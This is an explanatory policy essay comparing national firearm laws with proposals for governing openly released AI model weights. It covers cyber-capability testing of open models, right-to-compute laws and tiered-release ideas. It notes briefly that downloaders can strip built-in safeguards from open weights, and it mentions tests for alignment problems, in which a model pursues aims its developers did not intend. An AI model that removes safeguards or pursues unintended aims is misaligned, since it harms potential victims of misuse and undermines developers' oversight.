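# What firearm laws around the world can and cannot teach about governing openly released AI models

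## What is being compared: firearm laws and openly released models

Firearm laws set out who may own which guns and on what conditions. Almost every country has such laws, but they differ a great deal. Japan has about one civilian gun for every 330 people, while the United States has more guns than people. Governments now face a related question about artificial intelligence (AI), because some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download. A model that can repair a company's software can also help a stranger break into it. Several countries let large numbers of people keep guns and still see few shootings, so their rules are an obvious place to look for ideas. But copying a file costs almost nothing, unlike making another rifle, so how far the rules carry over depends on the details of the laws and the models.

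### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) likens the weights to the wiring of a brain, with hundreds of billions of values encoding language patterns, reasoning abilities and knowledge. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights, turns the question into numbers and calculates a reply one fragment of a word at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this without the developer's staff, training data or consent.

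Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send questions and receive answers over the internet. Because every request passes through the provider, the provider can screen it for signs of misuse, refuse it, keep a record or close the user's account. The provider can also fix a weak safeguard quickly or switch the model off for everyone. The most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work this way.

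An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot withdraw, monitor or update copies outside its own servers. It can publish a better version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" where a model has dangerous abilities.

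The institute also lists benefits. Users can run the model privately without sending data to a provider, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. Some safety research needs direct access to weights. The irreversibility of release also benefits users, such as a hospital or factory that has built something on the model, because no provider can alter or discontinue the model they depend on.

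Developers often call such models "open source", though they mainly release the weights. They attach legal terms of use to the download, often calling them a licence, but no official vets the downloader. The terms restrain only people who choose to obey them or whom a court can reach.

The line between hosted and open models is blurred in practice. Many people use open-weight models through somebody else's servers because the largest ones are too big to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has three trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up about three terabytes, roughly a hundred times the working memory of a good laptop. A model with 27 billion weights, stored the same way, fits on one well-equipped desktop.

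### Where open models stand at the end of 2026

The leading open models are mostly Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks downloads and other measures of use, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and were more than 400 million downloads ahead by March 2026. Download counts are a rough guide, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same file many times, but other evidence also points to a Chinese lead. *Hugging Face报告*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarised an autumn survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which most of the site's most popular open models came from Chinese developers. Developers had built more than 170,000 further models on top of Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

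Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights in November. Before the weights were out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 points on a general index, about twice the median of 27 for comparable models (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Closed models have since improved, and in early December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best of them on the same index. The research group Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability.

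In July 2026 the UK institute, AISI, estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, the skill that worries governments most immediately. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI finds the earlier closed model that a new open model equals and counts the months between their release dates. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some normally needing a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this network as Claude Opus 4.5,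 released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underrates the open models, since the testers made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

The gap between closed and open models can stay the same in months while the models people can download become much more capable. Two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In July, the institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and found it well below the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But by December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new and better-defended networks, though neither completed the institute's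 hardest one. AISI said the delay had "broadly held", but the open models released after that delay are a good deal more capable than they were a year ago.

### The parts of a firearm regime

Firearm regimes consist of separate rules, and a country can be strict on some and relaxed on others. Describing a country as having more or less "gun control" overlooks these differences.

Legislators usually start by classifying weapons by capability: how fast they fire, how many rounds they hold, and how easily they can be concealed. A hunting rifle reloaded by hand tends to fall into a lenient class and a pistol into a stricter one. Most countries almost entirely prohibit private ownership of fully automatic weapons.

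A firearm licence, or permit, gives a particular person official permission to buy or hold guns. Before granting it, an authority may check the applicant's age, criminal record, health or reason for wanting a weapon. Under a shall-issue rule, the authority must grant the permit to anyone who meets the set criteria. Under a may-issue rule, it can still refuse, so a police officer can act on a bad feeling about an applicant, but also on prejudice. Many countries also require a course or an examination in safe handling and the law.

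Registration links a particular gun to a particular holder, normally through the serial number, so that the police can trace the gun or collect it from someone who has lost the right to have it. Coverage varies widely by country. *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017*, published by the Geneva research project Small Arms Survey, estimates that official records covered 88 percent of civilian guns in Australia, 86 percent in Finland, 61 percent in the Czech Republic, 34 percent in Switzerland and about 0.3 percent in the United States, which has no general national register. An unregistered gun is not necessarily illegal, because its owner may have bought it before registration was required.

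Other rules govern how owners store and carry guns. Storage rules may require owners to keep guns in a locked cabinet or store ammunition separately. These rules guard against theft and keep guns away from children, and they also delay a person acting on impulse from getting a loaded gun by some minutes. Researchers call that last effect means restriction, which is preventing harm by making a dangerous tool harder to reach when someone intends to use it. Rules on carrying determine whether an owner may take a gun out in public, loaded or unloaded, visible or concealed. Some countries that readily let people own guns rarely let them carry one.

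Dealers may have to check the buyer's permit, keep sales records, secure their stock and report losses, so a few thousand shops do much of the state's checking. The state can also regulate ammunition, which every gun needs and owners use up. It can require a permit for each purchase or limit quantities, and these rules affect even owners whose guns it has no record of.

### Six countries side by side

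The table compares gun ownership with gun deaths. The ownership figures come from the Small Arms Survey and the homicide rates from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* lists the United States, Uruguay and Venezuela as the countries with the highest gun suicide rates in 2021. Venezuela's rate was the lowest of the three at 3.04, so the other five countries in the table must all have rates below that.

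| Country | Civilian guns per 100 people, 2017 | Gun homicides per 100,000 people (year) | Gun suicides per 100,000 people, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 27.6 | 0.135 (2023) | below 3.04 |
| Finland | 32.4 | 0.180 (2022) | below 3.04 |
| Czech Republic | 12.5 | 0.259 (2023) | below 3.04 |
| Australia | 14.5 | 0.095 (2023) | below 3.04 |
| Japan | 0.3 | 0.003 (2019) | below 3.04 |
| United States | 120.5 | 4.421 (2023) | 6.19 |
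| Source | Small Arms Survey | UNODC | *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* |

Finland has roughly a quarter as many guns per head as the United States and about one twenty-fifth the gun homicide rate. The table doesn't show that Finnish law caused the difference, mainly because these countries differ in so much besides their gun laws. IHME's *On gun violence, the United States is an outlier* (2021), from a health-statistics institute in Seattle, notes that research has linked gun homicide in the ten countries with the highest rates to drug cartels, smuggled American guns and weapons left over from wars. Even within the United States, the institute's rates range from 1.1 per 100,000 in New Hampshire to 14.4 in Washington, DC, although the same federal law applies in both places and Washington's local gun laws are stricter. Strict laws may well be a response to violence,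 in which case a simple comparison makes them look useless or even harmful.

The numbers are also less reliable than their three decimal places imply. Small countries have so few gun homicides that a handful of deaths noticeably changes the rate. Switzerland's rose from 0.085 in 2014 to 0.205 in 2015, a difference of about ten deaths. The Czech rate nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023, when a student shot 14 people dead at Charles University in Prague. Karp (2018) warns in *Estimating Global Civilian-Held Firearms Numbers* that the Small Arms Survey's ownership figures "can only approximate reality" because owners conceal many guns. Databases also differ on deaths. IHME puts the American gun homicide rate at 33 times Australia's after adjusting for age, while the UNODC figures in the table imply about 47 times.

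A further difficulty is that a low rate of gun suicide does not mean a low rate of suicide, since people who cannot get a gun may turn to another method, which researchers call substitution. Guns account for more than half of suicides in the United States and on average less than a tenth in other highly developed countries, according to *Fallacy of attributing the U.S. firearm mortality epidemic to mental health*. Switzerland's rate of gun suicide is high for central Europe, particularly among men, according to *Worldwide suicide mortality trends by firearm (1990–2019)*. The rate fell in Switzerland and Finland between 2000 and 2019, but it also fell in nearly every other highly developed country, under very different laws, so the decline alone does not prove that any one country's rules worked. Studies that follow one place before and after it changes its law, and compare it with a group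 that kept the old rules, come closer to showing cause.

### Four views

Few people in the dispute over open models compare them with guns, but three of their positions resemble familiar kinds of gun law. Some want wide access with few conditions, arguing that open models spread knowledge and power and that restrictions mostly burden people who mean no harm. Others would keep access wide but attach conditions, much as Switzerland does with its permits and duties for gun owners. A third group would keep only the most dangerous class of models out of general circulation, as most countries do with machine guns. A fourth group rejects the parallel, holding that weights are files, closer to published information than to weapons, and that rules made for physical objects are therefore the wrong place to start.

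## The case for wide access with few conditions

Most people who want open models to circulate freely argue from innovation, competition or free speech. A smaller group, nearly all American, argues explicitly from gun rights. The two groups want similar policies, but gun-rights advocates take the argument further, because they accept that a technology is dangerous and treat the danger as a reason to spread it.

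### The argument from the Second Amendment

The gun-rights group Open Source Defense makes the comparison most directly. Its newsletter *OSD 384* came out in July 2026, just after the public had lost access for 20 days to Fable, a hosted model from Anthropic. The group complained that Anthropic and OpenAI were letting the US government control their models, and thought this could become "more destructive to freedom than any gun control law". Americans usually defend technology under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech. Open Source Defense prefers the Second, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, because it "embraces the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralized". The group expects the benefits of wide ownership to take care of the harms. It would likewise protect the right to create, sell, buy and possess AI.

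The venture capitalist Katherine Boyle (2025) makes a broader and vaguer version of this argument in *The Right to Bear Technology*. Boyle notes that the Second Amendment is the only amendment that gives Americans a right to a specific piece of technology, and describes technology in general as the "enforcement layer" for their other rights. The essay relies mostly on the early history of Silicon Valley, when the Department of Defense was a major buyer; in 1965 it bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits. Boyle credits the industry's later success to an American belief in using technology freely. But the essay never mentions AI, and Boyle concedes that most technology has no specific constitutional protection. The history also fits poorly with a right against the state, since the state was the industry's main customer.

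In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports a slogan adapted from the gun debate, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". He also mentions people who trust in a "good guy with an AI", but he is neutral about open models himself. Not all gun owners see AI as an ally. *Does AI Pose a Threat to the 2nd Amendment?* (2026), in the National Rifle Association magazine American Rifleman, raised the possibility that AI systems want to dismantle gun rights.

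The argument behind the slogan is that restrictions mainly burden people who meant no harm, since a burglar doesn't apply for a firearm licence and a criminal hacker wouldn't ask permission to download a model. This is only partly true for guns. Criminals mostly use guns that were first sold legally, so a country that keeps the legal supply small can keep the illegal supply small too. Japan's near absence of gun homicides is hard to reconcile with the slogan. The argument fits published model weights better, because a single surviving copy can supply everyone, and a US ban would not delete Chinese models from computers abroad. It fits unreleased models less well, because only a few companies can build the most capable ones, and a rule for those companies would not depend on downloaders obeying the law.

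Supporters also argue that dispersed power keeps both governments and large companies in check. Alexander contrasts "free yeomen" with "corporate serfs", since users can own an open model, while a hosted one comes with the provider's restrictions. A commenter on the Open Source Defense essay adds that governments can easily pressure companies with huge losses and building costs, but not people running models on their own machines. The commenter compares this with the "crypto wars", the American dispute over strong encryption, and thinks encryption's defenders won mainly because nobody could stop the software. The argument is weaker for the largest open models, because many users would have to rent servers from a company to run them.

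Misuse would still happen, but supporters expect more capable defenders to contain it. An earlier Open Source Defense newsletter, reposted in Shooting News Weekly's *How to Preserve Gun Rights* (2024), argued that decentralised decision-making is "the best way to solve emergencies", especially when people are shouting that something is too dangerous. It called guns "the original e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The analogy with guns can't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers from open models, because that is a question of evidence.

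Finally, supporters of wide access fear that officials who gain a licensing power will expand it. Where states already ban some guns, Open Source Defense wrote in a passage reposted in Shooting News Weekly's *Surviving Threats to Our Rights Have Only Made the Gun Culture Stronger*, the bans "only ratchet tighter over time". In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault express the same fear about AI, citing SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its computing thresholds would have covered only the largest developers, but Barkley and Chinault think it would have set a "permission slip precedent" for lower thresholds later.

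American gun history gives this fear mixed support. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 and let the ban lapse ten years later. Open Source Defense estimates that the country had fewer than 700,000 such rifles at the time of the ban and has about 50 times as many now. The group also says that, outside the strict states, each failed attempt at restriction makes the next one less likely to succeed. Gun controls can evidently loosen as well as tighten, and they have loosened in most of the United States.

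### The American rules behind the argument

The Second Amendment opens with the need for "a well regulated Militia" and then protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms" (Weaver, 2022, *Everything Is Not Terminator AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*). Lawyers argued for decades over whether the right belonged to individuals or only to people serving in a militia. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence.

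Courts now apply the test from *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), which struck down New York's may-issue rule for carrying a concealed handgun. That rule required applicants to show a special need to defend themselves. If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Evidence that the restriction saves lives is not enough, so judges look for similar laws from earlier centuries. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court explained that the old and new laws need not be identical, and it upheld a ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. States may still require a permit to carry if they use shall-issue rules.

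US federal law doesn't require a licence to own an ordinary gun. Dealers must have a licence and run a background check on each buyer, but federal law doesn't require a check when someone who isn't in the business of selling guns sells one to a person in the same state. People convicted of serious crimes, among others, may not possess guns, and civilians may not buy machine guns made after May 1986.

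The states add their own rules, which vary widely. More than half let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit, but Illinois requires residents to hold an identity card before they may own any gun, and several states ban many semi-automatic rifles. The federal government has begun to contest some of these bans, and Open Source Defense notes that the Department of Justice is suing California and Virginia. "American gun law" is a loose model for AI policy because the conditions a person faces depend so much on the state.

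Bruen would also be an odd test for AI. There were no software laws in the eighteenth century, so a court that insisted on close historical precedents could strike down nearly every restriction, whatever the danger. Open Source Defense and Boyle offer a political analogy and don't claim that courts should already treat AI models as arms.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana put a related idea into law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", a term that includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A Montana city that banned residents from running AI models above a certain size at home would have to show that the ban was needed to prevent a harm of the highest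 importance, and that no less restrictive rule would prevent it.

This is close to what American lawyers call strict scrutiny, a test that courts apply to many restrictions on speech and that the Supreme Court declined to use for guns in Bruen. The act also bases the right on the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution. The act does not mention arms, so the parallel with gun rights is not part of its own reasoning. An online *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures* comes closer to gun rights by proposing a constitutional amendment that ends, like the Second Amendment, with "shall not be infringed".

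Supporters value the act mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the government. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model state bills, writes in *Communications and Technology* that such a law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". Tanner Avery of Montana's Frontier Institute, which campaigned for the act, warned that requirements on AI developers could stifle open-source models and start-ups, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

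The right in Montana's act has limits. The act lists some compelling interests that can justify restricting it, including action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, and leaves room for others. It also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. An earlier version required a means of shutting such systems down, but legislators removed that requirement. The act binds only state and local government, so Congress could still restrict open models in Montana. A later state legislature could also change or override the act, because it is an ordinary statute. The act protects people who own or use computing tools, so it helps someone who has downloaded a model more clearly than a developer who wants to publish one.

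The first disputes under the act have been about data centres. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a county vote, but officials were unsure whether they could regulate the project. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the county commission's chair as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports that a local company, CubCloud AI, sued the city of Missoula in November 2026 over zoning rules that block data centres. The company's lawyers say the city could have dealt with noise, light and pollution through narrower rules.

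Other states have been slower to follow than the campaign's publicity implies. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. New Hampshire's House passed a full version by voice vote in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and it did not become law. An earlier attempt to amend the state's constitution failed in the House. An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. Legislators also introduced bills in South Carolina and Virginia. LSSC, a group that opposes state limits on local powers, reports in *State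 Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) that most of these bills draw on ALEC's model. An Idaho bill died in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Large technology companies favour a similar policy on open models without appealing to gun rights. Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that by July 2026 people in Washington were speculating that the Trump administration might restrict open models, partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a public letter opposing such restrictions.

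The signers first argue that a university or small company can build on an advanced open model without training its own or paying top prices for routine work. They expect this to increase competition among developers and among companies that sell chips, servers and applications. Customers also gain the privacy and control that AISI counts among the benefits of open models. On security, the signers argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

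They also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their answer is to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a sensible rule for a product a company can recall, but with open weights the protections would come after copies have spread.

Many signers would profit from the policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which defends open models, describes the familiar strategy of "commoditizing a complement", in which a company helps make one product cheap so that people buy more of another. It argues that this isn't sinister, because customers who find free models good enough have decided that the best closed ones aren't worth their price. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment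 firm that published Boyle's essay on its website, signed the letter too. The firm had already made an economic case in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026), where Ramaswamy and Perault expect cheap, modifiable tools to become the foundation of AI development worldwide.

The word "premature" leaves open what the signers would accept later. Anthropic did not sign, but Alexander quotes it as supporting open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander adds that the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year, at which point Anthropic's support would no longer cover those models.

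### Harm to other people

A right to own a gun or use an AI model limits what the government may do to the person who holds that right. It does little for others who never chose the risk, such as a neighbour whom the gun owner shoots or a hospital whose network a stranger shuts down with a downloaded model.

Barkley and Chinault reply that the right to compute "is not a right to break the law". Fraud and theft remain crimes whatever tools the offender uses, and they want legislators to regulate harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone. Open Source Defense takes the more radical view that some disruption and danger are desirable and that faster innovation will fix the rest. Its main example is the internet, which governments regulated lightly and which it credits with at least tens of trillions of dollars in consumer benefits. Its cautionary example is nuclear power, which it says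 regulation set back by 50 years.

The argument for regulating conduct is strongest when the police can find the offender and a court can repair the damage. Someone who fires a gun is usually near the victim, but someone who attacks a company with an AI model may be on another continent and may never be identified. Critics also doubt that good uses will reliably cancel out bad ones. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* calls relying on this "a wild gamble that the good guys will overwhelm the bad guys" and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, exempted biological threats from a similar strategy.

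American gun law restricts access as well as punishing misuse. Congress has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but background checks, the ban on possession by people with serious convictions and the limits on machine guns all apply before anyone is hurt. An open model released without conditions has no equivalent of the dealer's background check, so the proposal for AI is more permissive than the gun law it takes as its example.

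If argument doesn't settle the matter first, Alexander expects criminals to use open models for hacking and do some billions of dollars of damage, after which the government will panic and ban the models. Alexander would still wait, partly because the movement for open models is too strong to defeat in advance and partly because its members might be right about defence. If the forecast is correct, supporters of wide access have a selfish reason to care about harm to strangers, since one bad attack could end the freedom they are defending.

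## The case for wide access with conditions, and the Swiss example

Switzerland also gives people a legal right to guns, but with conditions. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Weapons, Weapon Accessories and Ammunition* (1997), usually called the Weapons Act, guarantees the right to acquire, possess and carry weapons "in compliance with this Act", and most of its other articles set out those conditions. The Swiss authorities accept that many strangers will own dangerous objects, and concentrate on refusing the few people who look likely to misuse them. Several proposals for open AI models also combine wide access with conditions, but they rarely mention guns, and they mostly attach the conditions to the model, whereas Swiss law attaches them to the owner.

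### Three ways to acquire a gun

The Act sorts guns into three classes, which determine how much paperwork the buyer faces. The lightest rules cover single-shot hunting rifles and many rifles that the shooter reloads by hand. One example in *Waffen in Kürze*, a Swiss Army brochure on the law, is the Karabiner 31, once the army's standard rifle. The buyer needs no permit, only a written contract with the seller that records both people's details and the gun's serial number. Both must keep the contract for at least ten years. The seller sends a copy within 30 days to the firearms office of the buyer's canton, according to *Acquiring a weapon as a private individual*, a guide from fedpol, the federal police. The 26 cantons, which are roughly like American states, do most of the enforcement.

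The seller must also check the buyer's identity and age, and may hand over the gun only if nothing suggests that the buyer would fail the test for a permit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Waffen, Waffenzubehör und Munition* (2008), the government's detailed rules, explained how an ordinary person could judge this. A seller could normally trust a relative, or a buyer whose permit for another gun was less than two years old. A seller who had doubts had to see a recent criminal-record extract or, with the buyer's consent, ask the authorities.

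Pistols, revolvers and semi-automatic rifles with small magazines require a weapon acquisition permit, according to the Swiss government's public guide, ch.ch. A semi-automatic gun reloads itself but fires only one shot for each pull of the trigger. The Swiss Federal Assembly (1997) requires cantons to refuse applicants who are under 18, who are under certain kinds of adult guardianship, or whose criminal record shows a violent disposition, a danger to the public or repeated offences. Cantons must also refuse applicants if there is reason to believe they would use the gun to harm themselves or others.

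Applicants must give a reason for wanting a gun unless it is for sport, hunting or a collection. The law requires no course or examination. An adult with a clean record will normally get a permit, so the system is close to shall-issue. The fourth ground still leaves room for judgement, since officials have to predict what a person will do. The rules for foreigners are stricter. Those without a settlement permit need an acquisition permit even for a simple hunting rifle, and the 2008 rules barred citizens of ten countries, including Serbia, Turkey and Sri Lanka, unless a canton made an exception.

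The third class, which Swiss officials call "banned", includes fully automatic guns, semi-automatic guns converted from automatic ones, and semi-automatics with large magazines (more than 20 rounds for a handgun or 10 for a rifle). The label is a little misleading, because a canton can still allow such a gun through an exceptional permit if the applicant has a good reason, such as protection work, collecting or target shooting. Target shooters can get most of the semi-automatic guns in this class but not the fully automatic ones.

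These target shooters have to show after five years, and again after ten, that they still shoot. They don't have to show it again after that. Switzerland introduced this rule in 2019, when it adopted new European Union gun rules. Membership of a shooting club is enough proof. Shooters outside a club use fedpol's *Nachweis des regelmässigen sportlichen Schiessens*, a form on which they list at least five shoots on different days in each five-year period, each signed by someone in charge. An owner who never provides the proof can lose the gun, unless the canton grants a new permit or the owner passes the gun to someone entitled to have it.

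### From the application to the gun cabinet

Suppose a Swiss woman in Lucerne wants a pistol with a 15-round magazine to shoot at a local club. The magazine is small enough to keep the pistol in the permit class. She fills in a form and sends it to the cantonal weapons office with a copy of her passport or identity card. The office checks whether any grounds for refusal apply and asks the cantonal authority responsible for internal security for its opinion. If the office finds no reason to refuse, it issues a permit that is valid throughout Switzerland for six months and normally covers a single gun.

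She takes the permit to a dealer, who must have passed an examination and must keep the stock in secure premises and open the books to inspectors. The dealer reports the sale online within 20 days, and the canton records her name and the pistol's make, calibre and number. If she bought the pistol from a private owner, the owner would send the canton a copy of her permit within 30 days. She can keep the pistol indefinitely without renewing anything. The canton can take it away if one of the grounds for refusing a permit later applies to her, for instance after a conviction for violence. Doctors and others bound by professional secrecy may tell the police if she uses a weapon to threaten or endanger anyone.

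Article 26 of the Act requires her to keep the pistol in a safe place at home where unauthorised people can't get at it, and to report its loss to the police immediately. It doesn't require a locked cabinet, though ch.ch recommends one. The Canton of Zug (2021) advises owners to store guns and ammunition separately, to avoid shared cellars and not to tell outsiders where the guns are. She can be fined for careless storage, and anyone who deliberately buys or sells a gun illegally can go to prison for up to three years.

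She may take the pistol to the range, with the ammunition packed separately, but she can't carry it around town without a permit. To get one, she must pass an examination and show plausibly that she needs a weapon against a genuine danger. The permit covers one type of weapon and lasts five years at most. The requirement to show need resembles the New York rule that the US Supreme Court struck down in Bruen, so one of the main Swiss conditions would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

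The canton's register of guns has large gaps. Sellers have had to send in copies of acquisition permits only since December 2008, when a major revision of the Swiss Federal Assembly's Act took effect. Parliament also required owners to declare some older guns, including certain hunting rifles and, from 2019, the semi-automatics that had just moved into the banned class. But a pistol that someone bought in 1995 and still owns may not be in any register. These gaps help explain why the Small Arms Survey's estimate of registered guns in Switzerland is so low.

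### The militia and its rifles

The Weapons Act exempts the army, so army guns have separate rules. Military service is compulsory for Swiss men and voluntary for women. After basic training, most soldiers return for a few weeks at a time over several years and keep their equipment at home in between. Recruits receive their weapons under the Swiss federal government's *Persönliche Ausrüstung der Armeeangehörigen* (2018), the ordinance on soldiers' personal equipment. The army must investigate if there are serious signs that a recruit shouldn't have a weapon.

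The usual weapon is the Sturmgewehr 90, a rifle that can fire automatically. The state therefore gives thousands of young adults a kind of gun that no civilian target shooter can get. It first screens them and trains them for months, and it keeps ownership of the rifle.

Between periods of service, soldiers with a rifle must shoot a set programme once a year, usually at a civilian club. The Swiss defence ministry (VBS) excuses some of them, including soldiers whose weapon the army took away as a precaution and returned only after the end of July. The shoot maintains a basic skill. It also means other people see the soldier with the rifle at least once a year, which is a modest form of social oversight that a permit alone doesn't provide.

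The Swiss Army tells soldiers who keep their rifles at home to lock the rifle away and store the bolt separately, and the rifle can't fire without its bolt. It doesn't allow them to store the rifle in the slatted cellar compartments common in Swiss apartment buildings. Many people outside Switzerland believe that soldiers keep the rifle loaded and ready, possibly because soldiers did keep a sealed tin of ammunition at home until 2007. At every period of service the army checks that the numbers on the rifle and the bolt match the soldier's service record. A soldier who loses either part has to tell the police, pay for it and accept a punishment.

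Soldiers who leave the army can return the gun, and some can buy or borrow it. A buyer needs an acquisition permit and, for a rifle, a record of recent shooting. The army first alters the rifle so that it no longer fires automatically. The Act normally bans rifles altered in this way, but it exempts an owner who gets one directly from the army. The next owner needs an exceptional permit. Soldiers who left in 2025 and wanted to borrow their weapon needed an acquisition permit and at least four official shoots with that weapon in the previous three years (Canton of Appenzell Ausserrhoden, 2025).

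In February 2011, 56.3 percent of Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative that would have moved army guns from homes to arsenals, required private owners to show that they needed a gun and could handle it, and created a national register. Because the initiative combined several changes, the result doesn't show what voters thought about storing army guns in arsenals alone.

### The Czech Republic and Finland

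The Czech Republic has stricter requirements for owning a gun than Switzerland but much looser rules on carrying one. Applicants must pass a written and a practical examination, present a health certificate and have a clean record. If they meet these requirements, the police must grant the licence. Most licence holders may carry a concealed handgun for self-defence. In 2021 parliament amended the country's charter of rights to include a right to defend oneself or others with a weapon, under conditions set by law.

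The student behind the Charles University shooting owned guns legally. The Czech parliament passed a new firearms act in 2024, which took full effect in January 2026. It requires health checks every five years instead of every ten, requires dealers to report suspicious purchases, and lets doctors find out whether a patient owns guns.

Finland issues a permit for each gun, and the applicant must name an approved purpose, such as hunting or target shooting, but not self-defence. In 2007 a young man with a legally owned pistol killed eight people at a school in Jokela, and in 2008 another young man, also with a legally owned pistol, killed ten at a college in Kauhajoki. Parliament then raised the minimum age for a handgun permit to 20 and required applicants to show two years of active shooting. A first handgun permit now lasts at most five years.

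Both countries continued to allow wide gun ownership after these attacks but changed the conditions. They could apply the new conditions to existing gun owners because the authorities knew who most of them were. This does not show how much screening and training affect violence, but a country that can tighten its rules later can reasonably start with fairly generous ones.

### Testing and tiered release

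Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the July 2026 industry letter on open models within days. He said Anthropic opposes banning open models, including barring American businesses from using Chinese ones. He argues that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been the goal.

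Amodei would instead require safety tests before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it has alignment problems, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones but wants each model tested to find out. His main disagreement with the industry letter is about timing, since the letter would tie protections to harm that has already happened.

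Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, develop a similar idea in more detail in *Beyond the Binary*. They propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as they can show to be safe. Most models could stay free for anyone to download. For models that cross a capability threshold, a tested level of dangerous ability, but are still useful to science, they suggest gated access, in which the developer checks researchers' credentials before letting them download the weights. Their example is UK Biobank, which controls access to a large collection of volunteers' health data in this way. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with a model without receiving the file. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

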